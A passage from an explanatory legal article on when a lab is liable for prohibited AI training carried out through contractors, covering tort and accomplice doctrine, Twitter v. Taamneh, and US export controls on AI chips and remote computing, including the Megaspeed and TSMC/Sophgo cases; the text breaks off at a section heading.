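# Liability for prohibited AI work done through contractors, cloud providers and other labs

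## How the law treats acts done through someone else

The law on liability for the acts of others determines when a person or company is legally responsible for what someone else did. This matters for artificial intelligence because a lab can easily hand over the work of building a model. It can hire a firm to collect data, rent computers from a cloud provider, or pay another lab to train a model. Suppose a law forbids a lab from carrying out a certain training run, the long computation that sets a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). If the lab hires a second firm to carry out the run and send it the weights, then without using its own computers, the lab gets the model it could not lawfully train.

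A restricted act is training, data collection, testing or research that a law, treaty, licence or binding pledge forbids or allows only with permission. The lab in the example is the principal, the party that directs or funds another's work or receives its output. The second firm is the contractor, a term that here covers service firms, cloud providers, other labs and grantees. Attribution means treating the contractor's act as the principal's own act or responsibility. The general rules on attribution are much older than AI and come from cases about building sites, burglars and illegal bars, so applying them to a training run is reasoning by analogy.

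### Links to the act, and states of mind

The lab in the example had three links to the run: it decided that the run should happen, and perhaps how (direction), it paid for the run (funding), and it got the weights (receipt of output). These links often occur together, but not always. A foundation may fund a project without choosing its methods or seeing its results. A company may download weights that somebody else has already trained, without having ordered or paid for the training. A parent company may order a run while its subsidiary pays for it and keeps the weights. A rule based on only one link will cover some of these parties and miss others.

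The principal's mental state is separate from its conduct. The highest level is intent, which means the principal wants the restricted act to happen. Knowledge means being aware that the act is happening or will happen, though under some laws awareness of a high probability is enough. Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk, while negligence means being unaware of a risk one should have known about. Some rules require no mental element, so the principal is liable however careful and honest it was.

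Many courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a case about inducing others to infringe a patent, the Supreme Court of the United States held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence do not suffice, as the National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* explains. The evidence against the defendant, Pentalpha, met even this stricter test. A lab would also meet it if it strongly suspected that its contractor would use forbidden data and struck the reporting clause from the contract to avoid hearing about it. A lab that never thought to ask is negligent at most. A lab that suspects but does not ask is reckless, but has arguably taken no deliberate step to avoid learning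 the truth.

### The independent contractor rule

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). In *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, Van Loo (2020) describes the long-standing position in cases and textbooks that a business is not liable for what its independent contractors do, except in unusual circumstances. He adds that the limits of a firm's liability have become more pressing as businesses rely on outside call centres, debt collectors, delivery services and ride-sharing drivers.

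The Ninth Circuit's *Independent Contractor*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, defines an independent contractor as someone who performs services for another without being subject to the other's control over "the manner and means" of the work. The label in the contract therefore does not settle whether someone is an independent contractor. A lab that asks for a model of a given size and quality has hired an independent contractor, but a lab that supplies the code, picks the data and tells the contractor's engineers each morning what to change begins to look like an employer.

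Section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that courts often follow, states the rule more narrowly than the usual paraphrase does. As quoted by the Iowa Supreme Court in *Van Fossen v. MidAmerican* (available on FindLaw), the rule concerns "physical harm caused to another" by the contractor, so it addresses who compensates an injured person. A training run that breaches a licence may injure nobody, in which case a regulator has to look to the terms of the licence, and the tort rule is background at best.

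The leading modern discussion comes from New York's highest court, in a case about serving court papers. A woman with a malpractice claim against a doctor hired a lawyer shortly before the time limit ran out. Two days before the deadline, the lawyer gave the papers to an outside agency and told it to serve them "immediately". The agency's process server delivered them on time, but to the doctor's secretary instead of the doctor, and by the time a court ruled the delivery invalid, the deadline had passed. The woman sued the lawyer. The lower courts sided with him because the agency chose the server and the manner of service, which made the server an independent contractor.

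Judge Titone, writing for the New York Court of Appeals in *Kleeman v. Rheingold* (1993), reversed that result. He accepted the general rule and gave its most common justification, that someone who cannot control how work is done should not bear the risk that it goes wrong. But he quoted a remark from an old Minnesota case that the rule is "primarily important as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". A second opinion in *Kleeman* counts about twenty exceptions in the Restatement. Titone sorted them into negligence by the hirer itself, especially dangerous work, and non-delegable duties.

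A principal is itself negligent if it chooses, instructs or supervises a contractor badly. Section 410 of the Restatement covers harm that a contractor causes by following directions the principal gave negligently. The rule that shields principals from liability for their contractors' wrongs exists because principals do not control the work, so that reason does not apply when the principal ordered the wrongful act. If a contractor trains a forbidden model exactly as the contract specifies, the barred lab can hardly argue that it had no say. The rule would protect the lab better if the contractor had copied a stolen dataset without being asked.

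The exception for dangerous work covers jobs that the principal should recognise as likely to create a special risk unless someone takes precautions. In *Sievers v. McClure* (1987), an Alaska case, a man's estate invoked it against a general contractor over missing safety devices at a worksite, and also claimed that the company had been careless in choosing its subcontractor. Section 413, which sets out the exception, refers to physical harm that arises while the work is in progress. That fits construction work better than AI training, where most of the harm people fear would come from later use of the model.

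Non-delegable duties are the exception with the most to offer a regulator. A non-delegable duty is one that a party still bears after hiring someone else to perform it, so that the contractor's carelessness counts against the principal however careful the principal was. Titone conceded that no clear criteria mark out these duties. The usual formula is that the responsibility matters too much to the community for the party bearing it to transfer it, which leaves the decision to judges' views of public policy. His reasons for putting the service of papers in this class were specific:

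- a mistake in it can cost the client her day in court, however good her claim;
- the profession's code forbids lawyers to limit their liability to clients in advance;
- clients reasonably assume that the lawyer, or somebody under the lawyer's direction, does this work;
- the state gives lawyers an exclusive right to practise because of their training and character.

The last reason applies most easily to AI work. If a government licenses a handful of labs to do dangerous research because it trusts their safeguards, a lab that contracts the research out gives it to someone the government never vetted. Courts also often invoke the exception when a statute or regulation creates the duty. Section 424 of the Restatement, as reproduced by ToxicDocs, an online archive of industrial documents, makes a party that must by law provide "specified safeguards or precautions" liable for a contractor's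 failure to provide them. A statutory duty to test a model before release or to guard its weights closely resembles that requirement, but a flat ban on training does not, because it is a duty to refrain. Whether hiring someone to do the training breaches the ban depends first on the ban's wording.

In *Kleeman*, the lawyer owed the duty only to the client, and the court left open whether a lawyer is liable to third parties for a process server's wrongs. The client still had to prove that the server had been negligent and that she would otherwise have won against the doctor.

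### Causing and aiding an offence

If breaking the ban is a federal crime in the United States, a different set of rules applies, which is harsher on the party behind the work. These rules are in section 2 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Principals* (2011), where "principal" has its criminal-law meaning of a person whom the law punishes as the offender. Section 2(a) covers whoever "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence, and section 2(b) covers whoever "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if that person or another did it directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) calls this a hidden feature of virtually every federal criminal statute. Congress need not mention helpers when it creates a new offence, because section 2 already covers them.

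Aiding and abetting under section 2(a) requires that someone committed the offence and that the accomplice contributed to it, even slightly, intending it to succeed. Prosecutors need not name or convict the person who committed it. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the accomplice must know about the crime while there is still time to walk away. A lab that orders a run it knows to be criminal, from a contractor that also knows, easily meets these conditions.

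Suppose the lab falsely tells the contractor that the government has issued a permit, and the contractor trains the model in good faith. If the offence requires guilty knowledge, the contractor has not committed it, and section 2(a) does not apply because there is no second guilty party. Section 2(b) is meant for this situation. The Congressional Research Service cites a man who set out to get a fraudulent driving licence from a state office. It made no difference to his guilt whether the clerk who produced the licence was in on the scheme or did not know about it. Prosecutors must show that the defendant deliberately caused the act and had whatever state of mind the underlying offence requires. The defendant need not know that the act is a crime, unless the offence itself requires that knowledge.

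A contractor may also be innocent because the ban binds only certain labs, leaving the contractor free to do the training run. This reason is more likely to apply in AI. Section 2(b), as worded, still covers the lab, since the act would be an offence if the lab performed it directly. But the Congressional Research Service also notes that the acts of the defendant and the intermediary, taken together, must amount to an offence. A named lab could dispute that point if the ban forbids it only "to train", but not if the ban forbids it "to train or have trained".

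The law treats people who only receive the product of an offence differently from those who direct it. In *United States v. Farrar* (1930) and *Rewis v. United States* (1971), customers of an illegal bar and a gambling den were not held liable for the business they patronised. Help given after an offence is complete is also not aiding and abetting; at most it makes the helper an accessory after the fact, with a lower maximum penalty. A company that buys finished weights and had no part in the training could rely on both rules, but the lab that commissioned the training could not, because it initiated the work. Legislators who want to hold buyers liable can create a separate offence for them, as Congress did with drugs, where the dealer is guilty of distribution and the customer of the lesser offence of possession.

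### Civil claims against helpers: Twitter v. Taamneh

A private claim for damages against a helper is harder to bring. The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). On January 1, 2017, an Islamic State (ISIS) gunman killed 39 people in the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 statute. It lets Americans injured by terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets the attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, that their algorithms recommended ISIS videos to receptive viewers, and that they removed too little ISIS content. All nine justices held that these allegations, even if true, did not amount to aiding and abetting.

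Congress had told courts to start from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision about a burglar's partner. Linda Hamilton kept the books for Bernard Welch's sales of stolen goods and had his customers make out their cheques to her. She was not present when he killed a man during a break-in, and nobody showed that she knew of it. The court still held her liable for the death, because her help served every burglary he committed and violence was a foreseeable risk of burglary. The court set three conditions for liability: someone committed a wrong, the helper was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and the helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself.

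The Supreme Court accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some role in its activities. The claim failed on the requirement of knowing and substantial assistance. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, treated this as a single inquiry in which more help can make up for less knowledge, and the reverse. Courts can more easily infer guilty participation from direct and extraordinary help, and they need stronger proof of it when the help is slight or remote. The platforms' help was remote because they dealt with ISIS at arm's length, like a billion other users, and their algorithms matched any content to any likely viewer. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms. Their remaining complaint was that the companies failed to stop ISIS, and inaction seldom creates liability without a separate duty to act. Thomas compared the companies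 to a telephone carrier, which nobody regards as an accomplice in the drug deals its customers arrange by phone.

The family also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS. The complaint did not state an amount, and Thomas observed that it could have been only $50. Paying a wrongdoer is thus not enough by itself to create liability, because the size of the payment and its connection to the wrong also matter.

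Under the ruling, a provider might still be liable if it supplies a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. Thomas's example was a drug distributor that mailed morphine to an illicit operation in quantities far larger than normal. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurrence that the case had reached the Court on the pleadings, with no factual record, and that its principles might not apply in other settings.

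A cloud provider that rents standard machines by the hour, on the same terms to everyone, is close to the platforms in *Taamneh*. Knowing in general that some customers break the rules will not make it an accomplice in any one customer's training run. For a very large run, however, the customer may reserve thousands of chips for months under a negotiated contract, and the provider's engineers may help keep them working together. If those engineers also know that the run is a restricted act, the relationship is neither remote nor indifferent, and a court could reasonably find that the provider gave the "unusual" service Thomas described. This inference rests on a terrorism case, and Jackson's caution applies to it. Copyright law has its own authority on service providers, *Cox v. Sony*.

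A statute can give the provider a duty of its own, such as checking who its customers are or cutting some of them off. Export rules on remote access to chips are the natural place to look for such a duty. But under the reasoning in *Taamneh*, a provider that ignored the duty would not, by that alone, have aided the customer's wrong. It would be liable for its own breach, and the customer's act would not be attributed to it.

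A helper can be sued only if the statute allows claims against helpers. In the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that the Chinese government used to find and persecute them. That is a closer connection than the one in *Taamneh*, but the claims still failed. One claim relied on a statute that lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Because the text did not mention aiding and abetting, the majority held that helpers were not liable under it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) describes the decision as largely ending such suits. Courts would probably read an AI statute the same way if it created a private right to sue and did not mention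 helpers. If the same statute made the breach a federal crime, prosecutors could still charge the helper under section 2.

### Four questions for each case

Export control, copyright, data protection and research funding each have their own rules on work done through others, and few use the terms of tort or criminal law. The rules can be compared by asking four questions about each set.

1. Which link to the act did the law require: direction, funding, receipt of output, or some combination?
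2. What did the principal have to know or intend, and did wilful blindness count?
3. Who had to prove it? In the cases above the burden lay on the injured party or the prosecutor, who must reconstruct from outside what two firms agreed between themselves. A rule that makes the principal show that it checked its contractor can reach the opposite result on the same facts.
4. Who bears the penalty? Under section 2(a) both parties are guilty, and under section 2(b) it may be the principal alone. In *Kleeman* the lawyer faced the client's claim, and the court did not decide whether he could then recover the money from the process server.

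## Buying restricted chips through subsidiaries and intermediaries

The United States controls exports of the most powerful AI chips partly to limit who can train advanced models. The controls cover shipments of hardware, not training, so they are a guide to restricted acts only by analogy. They are useful because regulators have spent several years dealing with buyers who act through other buyers. A Chinese developer that cannot lawfully buy the chips might get them through its subsidiary in Singapore or a company it does not own, or have another firm order chips from a factory on its behalf.

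The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain the rules on restricted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces them. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company in Malaysia that sends controlled chips on to China therefore needs a licence, just as an American seller would. The party that ships the goods is generally responsible for getting the licence, so the seller has to find out who the real customer is.

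### The headquarters test

The first AI chip controls from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were sent, so a Chinese company could avoid them by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in a country outside the controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this option from November 17, 2023. Since then, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips, or computers containing them, to any company that has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent does. Group D:5 is the Export Administration Regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

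The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. If a firm in Shanghai owns a holding company in Dubai, which owns a data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur, the operator needs the same licence as the firm in Shanghai. Ownership is enough, even if the parent did not direct the purchase, pay for it or plan to use the chips, presumably because a parent can usually give its subsidiary orders and take what it produces.

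The test is less clear for companies with several large owners. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, and BIS has not settled the question. The answer could determine whether a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a French company passes the test.

The original test, in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, applied only if the seller also had "knowledge", when it shipped the chips, that they were destined for such a company, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing items*.

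### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2026

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips. The rule also moved the headquarters test for these chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, alongside the new requirement. Four months later, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* noted that BIS had announced no change to older controls, including the one on companies with a Chinese parent. But for the most advanced chips, that control now existed only in a provision that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. Exporters asked whether they could now sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia without a licence.

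The Bureau of Industry and Security answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. The headquarters test still applied in every country outside the United States, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. For other buyers, the agency continued its policy of not enforcing the worldwide requirement. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added in June that the guidance covered both the chips and products containing them.

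The change of section also meant that a seller could violate the rule without knowing that its customer had a Chinese parent, because section 742.6 imposes strict liability, as Hogan Lovells points out. Under the 2023 version, a seller whose customer had thoroughly deceived it would have had a defence.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), says the worldwide requirement reverts to one for particular groups of countries. For sales elsewhere, the headquarters test therefore appears to be back in section 744.23(a)(3), along with its knowledge requirement.

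At the same time, BIS interpreted section 744.23(a)(3) broadly. The section covers shipments "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that these words have always included shipments on such a company's behalf, for example where it was the purchaser "directly or indirectly". Under this reading, a front company that buys chips for a Chinese developer would need a licence even if no Chinese company owns it. BIS advised companies that had breached the section under this reading to report themselves. It also applies the reading to some arrangements for renting computing power, a position that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises as retroactive.

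A licence requirement allows some sales, although it often works like a complete ban. A&O Shearman explain that BIS presumes it will refuse most applications involving China but considers certain less powerful chips case by case. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped by then.

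### Installed chips and the rules on helpers

The May guidance allows "bona fide operators" that otherwise comply with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips already in their data centres "until further notice". BIS did not define "bona fide operator", and Baker McKenzie think the term could cover several kinds of business.

Operators needed this assurance because General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Without the assurance, an operator that learned from the guidance that its chips had arrived without the necessary licence might have had to switch them off.

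General Prohibition Ten is stricter on recipients than the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which does not usually cover someone who gets involved after the offence is complete. A company that buys a data centre knowing that its servers contain smuggled chips commits its own violation when it runs them. A lender that knowingly finances the purchase also commits a violation. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" the EAR, as Mondaq reported, and told prospective users to check first that their supplier had every necessary authorisation.

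Section 764.2(b) of the EAR forbids anyone to cause, aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit or approve a prohibited act. Most of these verbs also appear in section 2 of title 18, the federal rule on accomplices to crime, but BIS can impose civil penalties under section 764.2(b) without a criminal trial. Unlike General Prohibition Ten, section 764.2(b) does not expressly require knowledge. A Chinese developer that tells a front company to buy chips for it can be liable for causing the front company's violation, even if the developer ships nothing itself. Collecting a penalty from a developer with no assets in the United States may be difficult.

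The front may also violate section 764.2(g), which forbids making false statements to BIS, directly or through someone else, to bring about an export. If the front gives a seller a false end-user certificate, BIS has a case against it without having to prove who its real customer was.

### The 50% rule for listed companies

The headquarters test depends on the country at the top of the ownership chain. A separate rule concerns owners on the BIS Entity List, which names companies and other bodies that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to supply them with goods that the listing covers. Traditionally, these restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too, so a listed company could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

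The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), often called the Affiliates Rule or the 50% rule, would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that their stakes are added together, so a company is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the third is covered even though the listed company's indirect share in it is only a quarter.

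Control alone does not meet the test. A listed company could hold 49% of another company's shares and choose most of its directors without triggering the automatic restriction on that company. However, MassPoint's *New BIS "Affiliates Rule"* (2025), a law firm's client alert, notes that signs of control, such as a significant minority stake, oblige the seller to make further checks.

The rule is not currently in force. BIS published it on September 30, 2025. It then suspended the rule for a year, until November 9, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS later extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce in which the United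 States agreed to suspend the rule and China agreed to suspend export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension does not affect the headquarters test.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers. It uses Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect that it diverted some of its chips to China. If it did so without a licence, the shipments were unlawful reexports, whether or not customers could lawfully rent the chips from abroad.

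The Commerce and Justice departments outlined the inquiry in a joint statement in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement made on-site checks. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is looking into whether companies reexported chips from its territory.

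On November 23, 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the department cited a risk of advanced chips reaching unauthorised users and will presume against granting licences to the seven companies. They include Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that Apex lent Megaspeed money in 2024 through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that pledged its whole business as security. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

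The listing does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law. BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has been involved in, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests (Federal Register, 2025). A prosecutor would have to prove a particular violation beyond reasonable doubt. In their joint statement, the two departments referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". They have not proved in court that the chips reached China, who ordered any diversion, or what Nvidia knew when it sold the chips.

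Even if the allegations are true, the ownership tests might not have stopped the sales. RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) describes a former executive as Megaspeed's controlling shareholder. The headquarters test applies to an ultimate parent company, and an individual is not a company. If she held her shares directly, the ultimate parent would be Megaspeed itself, which is headquartered in Singapore. Apex's loan would not make Alibaba the parent either, because a lender with security over a business does not own it. Apex could not have bought the same chips without a licence, since its ultimate parent is in China. The distinction between lending and owning also matters for AI training, because a principal can fund a project heavily without holding any shares in the firm that carries it out.

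That leaves the wording "for an entity", General Prohibition Ten and the rule on aiding a violation, most of which depend on evidence of what people knew. For example, prosecutors pursuing Nvidia over its sales would need to establish what it knew about where the chips were going. The fact that sales stopped in June 2025 would not by itself show what it had known earlier.

The listing may also have a gap. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former export-control official at the US National Security Council, argues that BIS left Megaspeed outside the rule that brings certain foreign-made products under the Entity List controls, so chips made abroad could still reach the company unless other US rules covered them. Other rules cover many of the chips at issue. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS kept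 its worldwide rule on foreign-made advanced chips and now requires a licence to send them to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. McGuire's objection therefore has less force for the most advanced chips than for other foreign-made products.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In the second case, a manufacturer may have made chips for a hidden customer. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the world's largest foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 US rules had also restricted foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for it. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September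 2020, and it informed the Commerce Department of the discovery.

Reuters then reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but it did not report a finding that TSMC had violated the rules. Civil penalties under the EAR can reach twice the value of a transaction, which helps explain the size of that figure.

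TSMC could be liable for these orders on either of two grounds. If the die was itself an advanced AI chip under the US rules, TSMC needed a licence to supply it to Sophgo, a Chinese company, regardless of Huawei's role. If the die fell below the limits, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew, or had reason to know, that the order was really for Huawei. A foundry can plausibly say that it did not know the die was an advanced AI chip, because it may produce only the die while another company packages it with memory to make the finished processor. It can also plausibly say that it did not know who the die was for, because the party that placed the order may conceal its own customer.

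The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on January 16, made that position harder to maintain. BIS now presumes that certain logic chips made with advanced production methods are restricted data-centre chips. The foundry can rebut the presumption by showing that BIS has approved the designer or that the designer qualifies as authorised under the rule. The 2025 rule also let the foundry rely on an attestation about the finished chip, for instance that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption concerns the chip rather than its recipient, but the main way to rebut it depends on who designed the chip, so a foundry has to investigate its customer before shipping.

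The November 2026 rule makes the presumption harder to rebut. The National Law Review explains that if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in China, or in any of several other groups of countries, the foundry can generally no longer rely on the attestation, and the designer must be approved or authorised. If the designer has neither status, the rule also requires a licence for the chips it covers, whatever their destination. Under this rule, TSMC would have had to resolve Sophgo's status before the first delivery, whether or not anyone had discovered Huawei's involvement. A front company that qualified as an authorised designer could still evade the check by presenting Huawei's design as its own.

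### Ownership tests and knowledge tests

An ownership test is comparatively easy to apply. A seller can ask for share registers, trace the chain of ownership to the top and refuse the order if it ends in China. A regulator can later check the same documents without having to prove what the seller believed. Because the test doesn't examine each purchase, it also catches subsidiaries that act entirely for themselves. But it misses a front company with no ownership ties to the buyer behind it, as it might have missed Megaspeed. A company that expects the test can also avoid it by lending instead of investing, keeping its stake below half, or having a trusted individual hold the shares.

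If a seller knows that a front company is buying chips for a Chinese developer, a knowledge test applies regardless of who owns the front. The seller's knowledge can be hard to prove, because the front and its customer usually hold the documents that would show the true buyer, often in a country where American investigators have no powers of their own. A seller that asks few questions is also likely to know little, and a test of actual knowledge won't cover it unless its ignorance amounts to wilful blindness.

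The foundry presumption addresses the evidence problem by requiring the party that wants to ship to prove a fact about its customer. If the customer will not supply the proof, the shipment needs a licence. Some of the burden falls on honest companies. Holland & Knight note that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised under the November rule and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS's new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is even less targeted, because it covers buyers there whether or not they are acting for someone else. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports, so even this rule depends partly on tracing ownership.

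## Renting restricted computing power from overseas data centres

A Chinese developer that cannot lawfully buy advanced chips can try to rent them. Its engineers send code and training data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and download the weights when training ends. No chip goes to China, and the data centre's owner may have no Chinese parent, so the headquarters test may not stop the data centre from getting the chips. The developer is the principal and the data centre is its contractor, though the developer usually directs the training itself and pays only for the use of the machines.

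BIS's published advice placed rentals of computing power outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as advising that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. Export law mostly regulates things that cross a border or change hands, and a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Kuala Lumpur does not take possession of a chip.

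*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest. It links these imports to data centres that served customers in China, but adds that some of the chips themselves probably went on to China.

### The policy statement of May 2025

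On May 13, 2025, BIS updated its earlier advice with a statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that three activities might need a licence:

- sending chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train AI models "for or on behalf of" a party with its headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China;
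- turning chips that a provider already has over to such training, which counts as a transfer within the foreign country because the end use or end user changes;
- supporting such training as a "US person" (a term that includes American citizens and companies), or performing any contract, service or employment that may assist it.

The warning rested on the "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR, which depend on what the supplier knows about the use of its goods or services. A supplier needed a licence under them only if it knew both that the training was for a party in one of the listed places and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data centre that trained a shopping assistant for a Shanghai retailer therefore needed no licence under these controls, even if it knew who the customer was. The second condition is hard to prove for a general-purpose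 model, because the developer may not have decided how the model will be used when it rents the chips, and has no reason to tell the data centre about sensitive uses.

The words "for or on behalf of" cover both a developer that commissions a model from someone else and one that rents machines and trains the model itself. But the statement referred only to where a party had its headquarters, not to its ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore fell outside the literal wording unless it was acting for the parent.

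The provision on US persons applies regardless of who owns the chips or where they are. An American engineer who helps a data centre in Johor train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency could need a licence for the work itself. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule. It added that suppliers "may not self-blind" to avoid needing a licence.

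### The licence requirement in section 744.24

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 no longer requires knowledge of a military purpose. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology when three conditions are met:

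1. The supplier has "knowledge" that the items are going to a particular data centre outside the United States.
2. The data centre provides, or will provide, computing power "to or for" covered companies, meaning companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Group D:5 country.
3. That computing power exceeds 12 million "aggregate TPP", a measure of the combined speed of the chips.

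Access can be direct or indirect. If a reseller in Dubai rents a thousand chips in Malaysia and lets a Shanghai developer use them, the Malaysian data centre is providing access to the developer through the reseller. BIS says it is concerned with both training and running advanced models, so a data centre used only to run a finished Chinese chatbot can also pass the threshold.

Section 744.24 applies to data centres in every foreign country, and WilmerHale notes that it does not exempt American companies that run data centres abroad. The same rule separately requires a licence to send chips to five named countries. Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's summary of the rule does not list, but this difference does not affect the rental control.

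The National Law Review points out that chips installed in US data centres have never left the country, so nobody has exported or reexported them, and that an in-country transfer under the EAR takes place only in a foreign country. By its terms, section 744.24 therefore requires no licence when a Chinese developer rents computing power in Virginia, though the supplier or the data centre would need one if the developer rented the same computing power in Malaysia. The US-person controls in the May 2025 statement could still apply if the provider knew that the model was for military intelligence.

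The rule also removes a common exemption for foreign-made products. The EAR normally do not apply to such a product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, known as the *de minimis* level. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company that reexports or transfers a foreign-made server containing covered American items cannot use this exemption if it knows of the prohibited use.

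### The threshold in chips

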